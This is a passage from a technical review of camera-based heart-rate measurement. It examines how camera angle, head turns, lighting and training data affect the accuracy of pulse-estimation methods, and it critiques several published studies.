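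Heads do make such movements, because each heartbeat pushes the body slightly. *Ballistocardiographic Artifacts in PPG Imaging* combined motion-sensor recordings from 54 people with a simulated face and found that these movements can seriously contaminate the pulse signal. The contamination was worst in colors other than green and where the light struck the skin at more than 45 degrees. POS cancels much of it, as it does other changes in brightness. Because the movement follows the heart's rhythm, it probably distorts the shape of the pulse wave more than the measured heart rate.

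Networks also have difficulty with profile views because most have learned from front-facing faces. In profile, an ear or the hairline may lie where a cheek would be in a frontal view, and the box that the software draws around the head includes more hair and wall. The pulse may still be detectable, but in a part of the picture to which the network has learned to give little weight.

### Better-angled skin or more of it?

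*Optimising rPPG Signal Extraction by Exploiting Facial Surface Orientation* measured how skin angle affects the pulse signal, using faces from the UBFC-rPPG dataset. Software estimated how far each small block of the face turned away from the camera, and the CHROM algorithm extracted a pulse from each block. The more a block turned away, the less its pulse resembled the one from the contact sensor. Excluding skin turned more than 45 degrees from the camera gave a cleaner pulse than using the whole face. A stricter limit did not improve the pulse further, presumably because too few pixels remained.

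This comparison can't separate the effect of the skin's angle from that of its place on the face. When someone faces the camera, the skin angled away from it is mostly at the temples and along the jaw, where blood supply and lighting may also differ.

Rohr, Witulla and Hoog Antink (2024), in *Skin Reflection Angle Useful for Region of Interest Selection*, repeated the test on six public datasets with 288 people, and on ten more people who turned their heads. Averaged across the datasets, a skin-angle limit between 45 and 60 degrees improved CHROM by only 0.1 bpm and did not improve POS. The benefit was clearest on UBFC-rPPG, the dataset used in the earlier study. They found no relation between the limit and accuracy in the recordings of turning heads, where skin angle ought to matter most. They concluded that more pixels usually help more than a better angle.

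That is good evidence against excluding slanted skin. It is weaker evidence about a camera at 90 degrees, because most of these faces still had plenty of well-angled skin in view.

### Six cameras and one heartbeat

Filming a person with several cameras at once is a better way to measure the effect of camera angle on error than asking them to turn their head. The cameras all record the same heartbeats, movements and light on the face, so any difference in error must come from the cameras or their positions. Turning the head adds movement, changes how the lamp lights the skin, and happens at a different moment, when the heart rate may be different.

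Oppelt and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany, used six cameras of the same model with identical lenses. Volunteers sat facing forward for about half an hour and rated how arousing they found a series of pictures. Diffuse light panels kept glare low. The team measured the pulse with a finger sensor and an ECG, cut the recordings into 30-second clips, and kept only those in which the two sensors agreed to within 1 bpm.

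They then ran eight pulse networks on the clips without retraining. Most came in several versions trained on different public datasets, giving 24 combinations. The training sets were PURE, UBFC-rPPG, BP4D (videos of people showing emotions) and SCAMPS (computer-generated faces).

The most accurate combination was iBVPNet trained on PURE. Its error rose from 1.81 bpm with its best frontal camera to 2.69 bpm with its worst side camera, an increase of about half but less than 1 bpm.

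The next table uses averages over the networks to show where the loss begins. Its angles rest on the assumption that 90 degrees in the team's coordinates means straight ahead, which fits the team's camera names. The frontal cameras sat 15 to 27 degrees above or below the face, so none was exactly head-on.

| Training data | 9° (frontal) | 16° (frontal) | 32° (frontal) | 55° (side) | 90° (side, "top") | 90° (side, "left") |
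|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE, 8 networks | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| UBFC-rPPG, 7 networks | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| BP4D, 4 networks | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| SCAMPS, 5 networks | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 14.1 |

Camera angles up to about 30 degrees made almost no difference. For networks trained on PURE or UBFC-rPPG, the error was clearly higher at 90 degrees. The four networks trained on BP4D all had their largest errors at 55 degrees and nearly recovered at 90. A loss of visible skin can't explain this, since less of the face is visible at 90 degrees than at 55. Oppelt and colleagues suspect that certain viewpoints were overrepresented in the training videos. If so, what a network has learned can matter more than how much skin is visible, but four networks are too few to be sure.

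### Where the summary and the results part ways

In Oppelt and colleagues' results, a side camera performed best in 5 of the 24 combinations, and in 10 at least one side camera beat at least one frontal camera. These are exceptions to their statement that frontal views did better in every combination. RhythmFormer trained on PURE had its lowest error, 5.04 bpm, from a side camera and its highest, 9.29 bpm, from a frontal one. PhysFormer trained on PURE had lower errors from two of the side cameras (8.17 and 8.33 bpm) than from any frontal camera (10.04 bpm or more).

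The five cases where a side camera did best don't overturn the main finding, because in each the network was so inaccurate from the front that it had little accuracy left to lose. The lowest frontal error was above 5.7 bpm in all five cases and above 10 bpm in four of them.

The reported range of degradation ratios needs a larger correction. The team divided the error from the worst side camera by the error from the best frontal one, and reported ratios from 1.37 (EfficientPhys trained on UBFC-rPPG) to 3.15 (DeepPhys trained on PURE). But the error of PhysMamba trained on PURE rose from 2.41 to 12.09 bpm, a ratio of 5.0, and the ratio for TS-CAN trained on BP4D was only 1.2. This method also exaggerates the effect of angle, because comparing the worst of three cameras with the best of three others would usually give a ratio above 1 even if angle had no effect. Averaging the errors within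 each group of three cameras gives ratios of 1.3 for EfficientPhys, 1.9 for DeepPhys and 2.1 for PhysMamba.

Oppelt and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tracking 478 points on the face, sorting the clips into thirds by how much these points moved, and comparing the frontal cameras with the side cameras within each third.

| Movement | Median error, frontal | Median error, side | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
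| Low | 5.84 bpm | 7.40 bpm | 27% |
| Medium | 5.87 bpm | 7.37 bpm | 26% |
| High | 7.24 bpm | 8.63 bpm | 19% |

The loss was about 1.5 bpm at every level of movement, so movement can't be the main reason for it. The frontal error was 1.4 bpm higher in the most restless third than in the stillest third. This difference is small partly because everyone sat facing forward and moved little.

The sorting is a little rough because the team measured movement in pixels, and the same nod covers more pixels when the camera is closer. Their statistical test paired results by network and training set, not by person, so it supports the claim that other networks of this kind would lose accuracy when the camera films from the side, but it does not estimate how much the loss varies between people.

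The frontal cameras stood 0.84 to 1.32 metres away, and the side cameras 0.81 to 0.88 metres. If this difference had any effect, it helped the side views, so the angle itself would reduce accuracy slightly more than measured. The effect was probably small, because the software shrank every face to between 72 and 128 pixels before passing it to a network.

Undetected faces are a more serious concern. The software dropped every frame in which it found no face, and the team do not report how many frames it dropped from each camera. Faces are harder to detect in profile. A correction for turned heads by Wei and colleagues relies on four anchor points, which their software often couldn't find beyond 60 degrees. If the software dropped long stretches of difficult video, the reported accuracy for the side cameras is too high.

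Dropping frames could also have the opposite effect. Suppose a 30-second clip loses 3 per cent of its frames and the software joins up the rest. The same heartbeats now fit into 29.1 seconds, so a heart rate of 75 bpm reads as 77.3. The missing frames would cause this error of 2.3 bpm even if the network detected every beat.

### Six hundred people and three devices

Egorov and colleagues built MCD-rPPG, a public dataset of 3,600 three-minute videos. Each of the 600 people sat still in front of three cameras, then did 15 squats in half a minute and sat for a second recording. The team compared heart-rate estimates from the frontal camera with those from the side, but did not give the angles in degrees.

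| Method | Frontal (bpm) | Side (bpm) | Side ÷ frontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 3.80 | 16.40 | 4.3 |
| OMIT, another formula | 4.78 | 22.35 | 4.7 |
| RhythmFormer | 2.82 | 7.33 | 2.6 |
| PhysFormer | 4.08 | 10.68 | 2.6 |
| iBVPNet | 4.83 | 11.42 | 2.4 |
| The team's own network | 4.86 | 14.01 | 2.9 |

From the front, POS was more accurate than three of the four networks. From the side, it was less accurate than all of them.

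Each view came from a different device, so these losses can't be attributed to angle alone. A webcam filmed the front, while a phone and a camcorder filmed the sides. All three recorded at 640 by 480 pixels, but they differed in lens, sensor and colour processing, and some ran at 24 frames per second and others at 30. The phone seems to have sent its video to the laptop through a webcam app, which may have compressed it and removed some of the pulse signal. Swapping the devices between positions for some of the volunteers would have separated the effect of angle from that of equipment.

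The meaning of the side-view result also depends on which views the networks were trained on. Their frontal errors match those that Egorov and colleagues report for networks trained on MCD-rPPG, so they did not come from another laboratory. But the team do not state whether they trained the networks on the frontal videos alone or on all three views. If they used only frontal videos, the side view was an unfamiliar angle on an unfamiliar device. If they used all three views, the networks had already learned from side faces, and the loss of accuracy would show how much less pulse information the side videos contain.

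The two formulas in the table, POS and OMIT, need no training, yet they lost more accuracy than any of the networks. A large part of the loss must therefore come from the side videos themselves or from how the software selected skin in them.

Timing errors may have added to the networks' loss of accuracy. The three cameras' clocks differed by up to about 0.2 seconds, which is nearly a third of a beat at the dataset's average heart rate of 92 bpm. Such a shift hardly changes a heart rate, but a network trained to match side videos to a shifted pulse wave learns the wrong timing. Egorov and colleagues found that the frontal camera lined up best with the finger sensor, though they attributed at least part of the difference to POS, the method they used for the check.

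### Why one loss is so much larger than the other

Three networks appear in both studies. The Fraunhofer figures in the next table are averages over the three frontal and the three side cameras for versions trained on PURE.

| Network | Fraunhofer, frontal → side (bpm) | MCD-rPPG, frontal → side (bpm) |
|---|---|---|
| RhythmFormer | 7.0 → 6.3 | 2.8 → 7.3 |
| PhysFormer | 10.9 → 10.1 | 4.1 → 10.7 |
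| iBVPNet | 1.9 → 2.5 | 4.8 → 11.4 |

For RhythmFormer and PhysFormer, the side-view errors are nearly the same in both studies, so the difference comes from the frontal errors. Egorov and colleagues trained and tested on recordings from the same collection, which made the frontal view easy and any loss from the side noticeable. The Fraunhofer networks were tested on new people, in a new room and with new cameras, even in the frontal view. These changes had already removed most of the accuracy that the two networks could have lost to an unfamiliar angle.

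That explanation doesn't fit iBVPNet, which did far better in the Fraunhofer recordings from both directions. The recording conditions are a more likely cause here. Egorov and colleagues used low-resolution video and scored ten-second segments, so a miscounted beat changes the estimated heart rate three times as much as in the 30-second Fraunhofer clips. Their volunteers also had heart rates of up to 153 bpm, so a wrong estimate could be much further off.

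The headline figures also differ because Oppelt and colleagues tested only neural networks, while the largest losses in MCD-rPPG came from formulas.

A third dataset helps to judge the role of the devices because its three cameras were the same model. In *MHAD*, Yu, Fei and colleagues (2024) filmed 40 people in real living rooms, with each camera 2 metres away. The volunteers watched television, used a phone, read, talked, ate and drank. The networks had been trained on UBFC-rPPG.

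| Method | Frontal (bpm) | 45° (bpm) | 90° (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 10.98 | 41.96 | 49.54 |
| EfficientPhys | 9.30 | 13.95 | 17.58 |
| TS-CAN | 13.39 | 16.27 | 17.87 |
| DeepPhys | 14.24 | 16.61 | 19.28 |

POS's error grew 4.5-fold from the front to 90 degrees, about as much as in MCD-rPPG, even though the camera model was the same, so a loss of that size does not require a change of device. An error near 50 bpm is far worse than always guessing a typical heart rate, which suggests that POS was mostly measuring something other than skin, or skin with no detectable pulse. Networks usually produce a wave with a plausible rhythm even when there is no detectable pulse, which may be why their errors grew only 1.3- to 1.9-fold.

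The ranking of the networks also changed. In the living rooms, EfficientPhys lost the most accuracy of the three, and DeepPhys lost much less. On the Fraunhofer recordings, with the same training data, the order was reversed, with average ratios of 1.3 for EfficientPhys and 1.9 for DeepPhys. DeepPhys's low ratio in the living rooms doesn't show that it is robust, because its error there was already 14 bpm with the camera in front.

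### Training on the side view, and when another angle helps

If unfamiliarity causes much of the loss, a network trained on side views should lose less accuracy on them. In a study by He and colleagues, existing networks were trained separately for each of three identical cameras, placed 45 degrees left, straight ahead and 45 degrees right. The study reports side results only for people who were moving their heads. PhysNet's error was 8.14 bpm from the front and 8.43 and 8.17 bpm from the sides, and PhysFormer's was 5.95 bpm from the front and 6.23 and 6.34 bpm from the sides. iBVPNet's error rose much more, from 5.51 bpm from the front to more than 8 bpm from the side.

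PhysNet and PhysFormer lost little accuracy, which fits the idea that training on a view helps, but the head movement makes this result hard to interpret. A turning head faces a side camera some of the time, which narrows the difference between the views. POS can't benefit from training, and its error also rose by only 10 to 19 per cent, from a very poor 17.15 bpm. A network that He and colleagues designed was much more accurate from the front, with an error of 1.10 bpm, which left more room for the error to rise. It was 3.99 bpm with only the left camera and 3.20 bpm with only the right.

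Some changes of angle reduce the error. *Diverse R-PPG (2020)* compared a camera aimed straight at the face with one aimed from below. A plain average over the face had a heart-rate error of 5.24 bpm from the front and 3.74 bpm from below, and two more elaborate methods also did better from below. A side view can also improve breathing estimates. Yu and colleagues estimated breathing rate from movement in the picture, and the error fell from 4.39 breaths per minute at the front to 3.95 at 90 degrees, where the rise and fall of the chest is easier to see.

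## Can face geometry or extra cameras make up for a bad angle?

Present evidence suggests that face geometry and extra cameras can only partly make up for a bad angle. Software can warp the picture of a turned head so that the eyes and mouth stay in their usual places. With this method, called CanonicalPhys, Wei and colleagues cut the error for heads turned at least 45 degrees from 19.08 to 14.90 bpm, which is still too high for most uses. Extra cameras can film skin that one camera misses. In a study by He and colleagues, three cameras gave an error of 0.90 bpm while people moved their heads, compared with 1.10 bpm for the centre camera alone with the same software.

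### What happens when a head turns

Turning the head moves some skin to new places in the picture and hides the rest, and software can't recover a pulse from skin the camera doesn't film. In the cylinder model of the face, the far edge of the skin starts to disappear once the head turns more than 20 degrees. A cheek centred 45 degrees from the nose is edge-on to the camera when the head has turned 45 degrees.

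Turning the head also shifts the skin that stays in view. If the face is 50 pixels wide, a turn of 30 degrees moves the nose about 12 pixels sideways, and the pixel that used to show the nose now shows the near cheek. Wei and colleagues found that one fixed pixel in real videos showed the forehead, an eyebrow and the temple at different times. As with profile views, a network trained on frontal faces then takes its signal from the wrong part of the image.

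Head turns seem to reduce the accuracy of trained networks more than that of formulas. *MMPD* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, tested a TS-CAN network trained on the mostly still faces of UBFC-rPPG. The network's error was 5.34 bpm when people kept still and 11.73 bpm when they turned their heads. The error of POS, a formula that needs no training, fell from 9.70 to 7.50 bpm. Since POS could still read the pulse about as well when heads turned, much of the network's added error probably came from images unlike those it was trained on.

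### Pinning down the eyes and mouth

CanonicalPhys adds a correction in front of FactorizePhys, a small existing pulse network. It works as follows.

1. A landmark program called MediaPipe locates the outer corners of the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
2. The software warps the picture so that these four points land on fixed targets. With the picture's width and height both counted as 1, the eye corners go to (0.30, 0.40) and (0.70, 0.40) and the mouth corners to (0.38, 0.72) and (0.62, 0.72).
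3. It multiplies each pixel by a weight that is high for skin facing the camera and low for skin seen edge-on.
4. FactorizePhys estimates the pulse from the result.

The warp moves a point $(x, y)$ to

$$x' = \frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1}, \qquad y' = \frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

It has eight unknowns, and each of the four points supplies two equations, which is exactly enough to solve for them.

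For the weights, the software looks up which way each part of a standard face points and rotates that direction with the person's head. This gives the angle $\theta$ between the skin's direction and the camera's axis, and the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-8(\cos\theta-0.55)}}$$

Skin that faces the camera gets 0.97, skin at 45 degrees 0.78, skin at 60 degrees 0.40 and edge-on skin 0.01. (Wei and colleagues print a plus sign before the 0.55. That would give edge-on skin a weight of 0.99, which contradicts the behaviour they describe, so it is probably a slip.)

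Two extra penalties guide the training:

$$L = L_{\text{pulse}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{agree}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{POS}}$$

$L_{\text{pulse}}$ penalises a poor match with the contact sensor. $L_{\text{agree}}$ is large when the network's internal signals at the forehead and two cheeks don't rise and fall together. They should, because one heartbeat drives all three. $L_{\text{POS}}$ penalises differences from the pulse wave that POS extracts from the warped forehead. The two extra penalties, $L_{\text{agree}}$ and $L_{\text{POS}}$, apply only during training.

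The warp's main weakness is that it treats the face as flat. Suppose the head is a cylinder with the eye corners 40 degrees to either side of the nose, and it turns by 40 degrees. The warp puts both corners on their targets, but the midline of the face lands 35 per cent of the way from the far corner to the near one instead of halfway, so the near side is too wide and the far side too narrow.

A moving head is another difficulty because, by default, the software uses one typical warp for a whole clip of 128 frames, about four seconds, and one warp can't follow a head that turns from left to right in that time. The default avoids separate warps for each frame because they could make the picture jitter. Wei and colleagues also tried separate warps, which did as well on UBFC-rPPG and better on PURE and MMPD, so the jitter seems to have mattered less than they feared.

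### Errors at each angle

The team trained three versions on MMPD and sorted the test results by yaw. The table gives the MAE in bpm.

| Yaw | Original network | Warp only | Warp, weights and agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15° | 11.95 | 11.21 | 11.50 |
| 15–30° | 15.76 | 12.23 | 12.27 |
| 30–45° | 16.21 | 17.36 | 15.65 |
| 45° or more | 19.08 | 14.90 | 16.57 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the degradation ratio, which here is the error in each band divided by the error under 15 degrees. The warp alone lowered it from 1.60 to 1.33 in the widest band, and the version with weights and the agreement penalty lowered it from 1.32 to 1.07 between 15 and 30 degrees. No version achieved both reductions. The version with weights and the penalty had a ratio of 1.44 in the widest band, and the warp alone did worse than the original network between 30 and 45 degrees.

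In their failure analysis, the team attribute that last result to the stretched near side of the face and say the weights corrected for it. They attribute the weaker result beyond 45 degrees to the agreement penalty, which trains the network to match the forehead with a cheek that is partly out of view. Both explanations are plausible, but the team added the weights and the penalty together, so the table can't show which of them caused either change. They propose counting each cheek only to the extent that it is visible.

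Beyond 60 degrees, the software often loses the four corners, so it leaves the frame unwarped and the correction doesn't help. The team make no claims about heads that nod or tilt. A flat warp should handle a tilt towards the shoulder well, but nodding would distort the face much as turning does.

The figures for strongly turned heads are uncertain. Fewer than 5 per cent of MMPD's frames have a yaw above 45 degrees, and the dataset contains only 33 people. Wei and colleagues don't report the number of clips in each band or how much the errors varied between training runs. They also didn't include the complete method, which has the POS penalty, in this test. And because people in MMPD turn their heads mainly when asked to rotate them, a large yaw usually comes with movement, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of head angle from that of movement. Oppelt and colleagues, in contrast,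 could measure a loss from the side while people kept their heads nearly still.

MMPD is a hard dataset, which may help explain why the error is above 11 bpm even for frontal faces. Tang and colleagues filmed with a phone, compressed the videos to 320 by 240 pixels, and included people with skin types 3 to 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). A TS-CAN network trained on PURE had an error of 3.06 bpm for skin type 3 and 15.43 bpm for type 6.

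Difficult videos can't be the whole explanation, because the original network's error across all of MMPD was only 7.65 bpm, which is lower than its error in every band. An average over the same clips can't be lower than all the band errors. Wei and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They may have scored the bands in short clips, where one miscounted beat in 128 frames changes the estimated heart rate by 14 bpm.

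### Gains without turned heads

CanonicalPhys also did better on unfamiliar datasets. After training on UBFC-rPPG, the complete method lowered the error from 2.97 to 2.01 bpm on PURE and from 13.69 to 10.91 bpm on MMPD. Wei and colleagues point out that the gain in bpm was largest on MMPD, where 14.3 per cent of frames have a yaw of at least 15 degrees, compared with 7.9 per cent in PURE.

The largest proportional drop in error doesn't fit this explanation. When the team trained on OBF, another collection of face videos, and tested on UBFC-rPPG, the warp cut the error from 3.98 to 0.86 bpm, although almost nobody in either dataset turns their head. The team think this is because the original network tended to overfit on OBF, meaning it learned details that don't carry over to other videos. The warp may have helped here simply by giving every face the same size and position.

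Choosing another network may reduce error nearly as much as the warp does. PhysNet, which uses no warp, had an error of 11.52 bpm on MMPD after training on UBFC-rPPG. That is 0.61 bpm worse than CanonicalPhys, whose error varied by about 0.8 bpm between training runs.

The extra parts can even increase the error. When the models were trained on MMPD and tested on PURE, the error was 1.15 bpm with the warp alone, 4.98 with the original network and 5.76 with the complete method. Wei and colleagues conclude that only the warp helps unconditionally, but their own result between 30 and 45 degrees shows that this claim is too strong.

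### Curved models and copied skin

A three-dimensional model of the face avoids the flat warp's distortion. Cantrill, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues (2024), in *Orientation-conditioned Facial Texture Mapping for Video-based Facial Remote Photoplethysmography Estimation*, fitted a mesh of 468 landmarks to each frame and unrolled it into a flat map. They blanked skin turned 45 degrees or more from the camera. A PhysNet network trained on PURE had an error of 8.63 bpm on MMPD's turning heads, compared with 12.25 bpm with ordinary face pictures as input. The error also fell for people who kept still, from 7.50 to 5.89 bpm, so here too some of the gain did not come from handling head turns better.

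The team chose the 45-degree limit by comparing results on MMPD itself, which makes the final figure too favourable. The effect is small, because the limit only reduced the error over all of MMPD from 12.69 to 12.19 bpm, compared with 14.91 bpm for ordinary pictures. Within PURE, the map slightly increased the error, from 1.32 to 1.64 bpm.

There is no good evidence yet that the curved model beats the flat warp. In tests that trained on PURE and tested on MMPD, the unrolled map lowered PhysNet's error by 2.7 bpm, and CanonicalPhys lowered FactorizePhys's by 3.3 bpm. This comparison is rough because the networks and video preparation differed. A mesh also depends on hundreds of landmarks instead of four, and the team did not test how landmark errors affect it.

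A later paper by Cantrill, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, *Facial Spatiotemporal Graphs* (2026), does not use the flat map. Its network, MeshPhys, follows each triangle of the face mesh through the video and passes information only between triangles that touch on the face. It gives triangles that face away from the camera a value of zero, so the hidden cheek adds no false colour. This rule does not exclude skin that faces the camera but is hidden behind the nose or a hand.

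Simpler methods replace the hidden skin with a copy of visible skin. In *Non-Contact Heart Rate Detection When Face Information Is Missing during Online Learning*, Zheng, Ci and colleagues (2020) counted the more visible cheek twice when its area was more than 1.5 times the other's. This worked when the head was turned 30 to 45 degrees. Beyond that, their software no longer found the face. They tested the method on only six people.

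Pei, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Heart Rate Estimation with Angle-guided ROI Optimization and Graph Signal Denoising*, divided the face into 60 small patches. When the head turns quickly, their program replaces the colours of each patch angled 60 degrees or more from the camera with those of the nearest better-angled patch. It then smooths the 60 pulse traces towards one another and excludes periods of fast turning from the final pulse. On the MMPD dataset, the heart-rate error of the POS method fell from 16.16 to 15.45 bpm with the patches and to 13.79 bpm with the whole procedure.

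Copied skin, like a filled-in mask, adds no new information about the pulse. Part of the improvement may come from leaving out the most difficult seconds. The copying starts only when the head turns faster than 30 degrees per second for more than half a second, so it doesn't help when someone sits still at a bad angle.

### Three cameras around a chair

Another camera can film the cheek that the first one misses. For *MVRD-Bench*, He and colleagues filmed 41 people with three identical webcams, placed 1 metre away at −45, 0 and +45 degrees. Each person sat still for one 65-second session, spoke for another and moved their head for a third. LED lamps in front provided dim light, at 35 lux. A finger sensor recorded the true pulse.

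Their software combines the views in several steps.

1. In the head-movement session only, it marks the pixels that changed between frames, estimates the skin's movement from facial landmarks, and redraws those pixels from the previous frame to compensate for it.
2. Two networks process each view. One concentrates on the rhythm of the pulse and the other on the appearance of the skin.
3. The software takes a weighted average of the three rhythm signals, with less weight for views that contain more movement.
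4. At each moment, it also compares the appearance signals across the views and combines them into a second estimate.
5. It mixes the two estimates in a proportion learned during training.

If $n_v$ is the average movement in view $v$, in pixels, the weight in step 3 is

$$w_v = \frac{1/n_v}{1/n_{\text{left}}+1/n_{\text{centre}}+1/n_{\text{right}}}$$

Movement of 2 pixels on the left, 1 in the centre and 4 on the right would give weights of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14. The weights depend on movement, not on how good the view is, so a camera that shows mostly hair can get a high weight if the hair barely moves.

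### What the side cameras added

He and colleagues tested the loss of a camera by replacing its video with black frames. The table gives the errors for the head-movement session.

| Cameras in use | MAE (bpm) |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Left and centre | 0.99 |
| Centre and right | 1.05 |
| Centre only | 1.10 |
| Left and right | 3.07 |
| Right only | 3.20 |
| Left only | 3.99 |

The centre camera contributes most to accuracy. Adding both side cameras to it reduces the error by 0.20 bpm, whereas adding the centre camera to the two side cameras reduces the error by 2.17 bpm.

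The amount of visible skin can't explain this. In the cylinder model, each side camera shows 76 per cent as much skin as the centre camera when the person looks straight ahead, so both together should give a cleaner pulse than the centre camera alone. Perhaps the side views were harder to use because the lamps stood in front, or because the software relies on OpenFace, the landmark tool that worked poorly on averted faces in the mask study by Speth and colleagues.

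Motion compensation helped more than combining the camera views. With all three cameras, the error was 4.23 bpm without the compensation, 2.05 bpm without the fusion module and 5.12 bpm without either. Three cameras without the fusion module did worse than the centre camera alone with the full software. The compensation also explains much of the lead over older networks, whose best error from the centre camera was 4.57 bpm. In the speaking session, where the software didn't use motion compensation, the centre camera's error was 2.00 bpm, hardly better than POS at 2.14 bpm.

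Small differences in the table deserve little weight. For the centre and right cameras, He and colleagues report an MAE of 1.05 bpm and a root-mean-square error of 1.03. Root-mean-square error counts large errors more heavily, so it can never be lower than the MAE, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### Did the same people appear in training and testing?

He and colleagues used the first 80 per cent of the samples in each session type for training and the last 20 per cent for testing. They don't state that the two sets contain different people, and whether they do depends on what a sample is and how the samples were ordered. If they cut the recordings into ten-second clips and sorted these by person, the test set covers about eight people, at most one of whom also appears in training. If they cut each recording at the 80 per cent mark, all 41 people appear in both sets. Heart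 rate usually changes little within 65 seconds, so in that case a network could score well by matching each face to the heart rate it had in training.

Tests on other datasets partly check whether the network relied on recognising faces, because that doesn't help with new people. After training on the head-movement session alone, the network had errors of 0.77 bpm on PURE, 0.83 on UBFC-rPPG and 0.69 on MCD-rPPG, which suggests that it learned much more than the 41 faces.

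PURE and UBFC-rPPG contain only one view of each person, and He and colleagues don't explain what input they gave their network, which expects three. Their result on MCD-rPPG is also surprisingly good. The best network that Egorov and colleagues trained on that dataset had an error of 2.82 bpm from the front, while the network from He and colleagues had a quarter of that error without being trained on those recordings. Another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the figure.

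### What each approach needs

| | CanonicalPhys | MVRD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | one | three, synchronised, around a fixed seat |
| Landmarks | four corners, plus the head's rotation | landmarks in every view |
| Computing | under 10% more time than the original network, apparently without landmark detection | two networks for each of three videos |

CanonicalPhys is the easier method to add to an existing system, but it depends heavily on its four corners. A surgical mask hides two of them. If the landmark program estimates their positions wrongly, the warp will distort the whole face, including the uncovered forehead. The method also can't help with a camera beside the person, because it starts to lose the corners at 60 degrees and a side view is beyond that.

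Extra cameras could help there, but only if at least one has a good view. If someone gets up or turns the chair around, all three may have a poor view. A faulty camera is also a risk. Taken literally, the weighting formula would give a frozen picture nearly all the weight, because nothing in it moves. The test with black frames doesn't show how the software would handle a faulty camera, since the team also used black frames in training, which prepared the network for each missing camera.

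The cameras must also be synchronised. Averaging two equal pulse waves a quarter of a beat apart produces a wave 71 per cent as high as the originals, and waves half a beat apart cancel out. The clock differences of up to 0.2 seconds in MCD-rPPG would amount to up to half a beat at 150 bpm.

Xiaobai Li and Guoying Zhao worked on both CanonicalPhys and MVRD-Bench, but neither study tests the other's method. Running CanonicalPhys on the centre-camera videos of the 41 people would show how close one camera with a warp comes to the accuracy of three cameras with fusion.

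## Why does a pulse model that works in one room fail in another?

A pulse model can fail in a new room because the video contains less usable pulse, which hurts every method, or because a network learned to rely on something that the new room lacks. Egorov and colleagues saw both in their tests with the MCD-rPPG dataset. On that dataset, a PhysFormer network trained on UBFC-rPPG had an error of 43.65 bpm, compared with 4.08 bpm for the same network trained on MCD-rPPG and 3.80 bpm for POS, which needs no training. The change of dataset doesn't account for all of the 43.65 bpm error, though, because that network also failed on UBFC-rPPG.

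### What changes with the room

The most obvious difference between rooms is the amount of light. In *Deep Learning Based Image Enhancement for Robust Remote Photoplethysmography* (2023), CHROM, POS and the PhysNet network all had larger errors at 8 lux and at 104 lux than at 42 lux. Since 104 lux is dimmer than most offices, the larger errors at that level probably had more to do with the camera's settings than with too much light. In *Generalization of Video-Based Heart Rate Estimation Methods To Low Illumination*, Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 people with two lamps at full power and again at a tenth of the dial setting. They found no significant effect of low light on four hand-built formulas, including CHROM and POS, perhaps because their dark setting was brighter than 8 lux.

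The colour of the light also affects accuracy. Incandescent bulbs give off little green light, which shows the pulse most clearly. In *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025) tested a phone-based network under five kinds of lighting and found the largest percentage errors in people with the darkest skin under incandescent bulbs.

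Lamps can also add a false pulse. Many flicker at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 times a second, and a camera takes too few frames to follow this. If it takes 29.6 frames per second, a flicker of 120 per second shows up in the video as

$$120 - 4 \times 29.6 = 1.6$$

cycles per second, which looks like a heart rate of 96 bpm. Nešković and Miljković (2026), in *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability Assessment*, found a rhythm of 2 cycles per second in several recordings that did not come from anyone's heart. They don't identify its source. They filtered it out, but the filter also weakens the pulse of anyone whose heart beats at about 120 bpm.

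The camera often changes along with the room. *Efficient Real-Time Camera Based Estimation of Heart Rate and Its Variability* (2019) traces errors on one dataset to video compression. On another dataset, errors were larger after a workout, but mainly because more of those videos had a low and unsteady frame rate, rather than because of the exercise itself.

Finally, people do different things in different rooms, so their heart rates differ. The volunteers in UBFC-rPPG played a timed arithmetic game and averaged 101 bpm, while those in PURE averaged 69.

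### Learning the usual heart rate

A network trained only on slow pulses may learn to predict slow pulses. *On indirect assessment of heart rate in video* (2020) describes a cruder shortcut. If the training data combine a dataset of children with one of adults, a network could identify each dataset by its background and output roughly that group's average heart rate. It would score well on similar videos but miss unusual heart rates, which matter most to a doctor.

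Vance, Speth and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Promoting Generalization in Cross-Dataset Remote Photoplethysmography*. They trained the same network separately on PURE, UBFC-rPPG and DDPM, then tested each version on the other datasets. DDPM is a set of mock interrogations with an average heart rate of 97 bpm. The network trained on PURE underestimated heart rates in UBFC-rPPG by 13.1 bpm on average. Its mean absolute error was 13.7 bpm, so nearly all of its error was underestimation. The network trained on UBFC-rPPG overestimated heart rates in PURE by 9.7 bpm.

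Their remedy changes the speed of the training videos.

1. Pick a target heart rate at random between 40 and 180 bpm.
2. Take a stretch of video whose length is 136 frames times the target rate divided by the true rate. To turn 70 bpm into 105, this is 204 frames.
3. Squeeze or stretch it to 136 frames, and do the same to the pulse wave from the contact sensor.

A second change, which they call modulation, makes the video speed up or slow down within the clip, so that the heart rate drifts.

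| Trained on → tested on | Original videos (bpm) | Changed speed (bpm) | Changed speed and modulation (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE → UBFC-rPPG | 13.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| UBFC-rPPG → PURE | 11.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| DDPM → PURE | 26.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| PURE → DDPM | 32.4 | 24.3 | 33.6 |
| UBFC-rPPG → DDPM | 14.9 | 18.6 | 32.9 |

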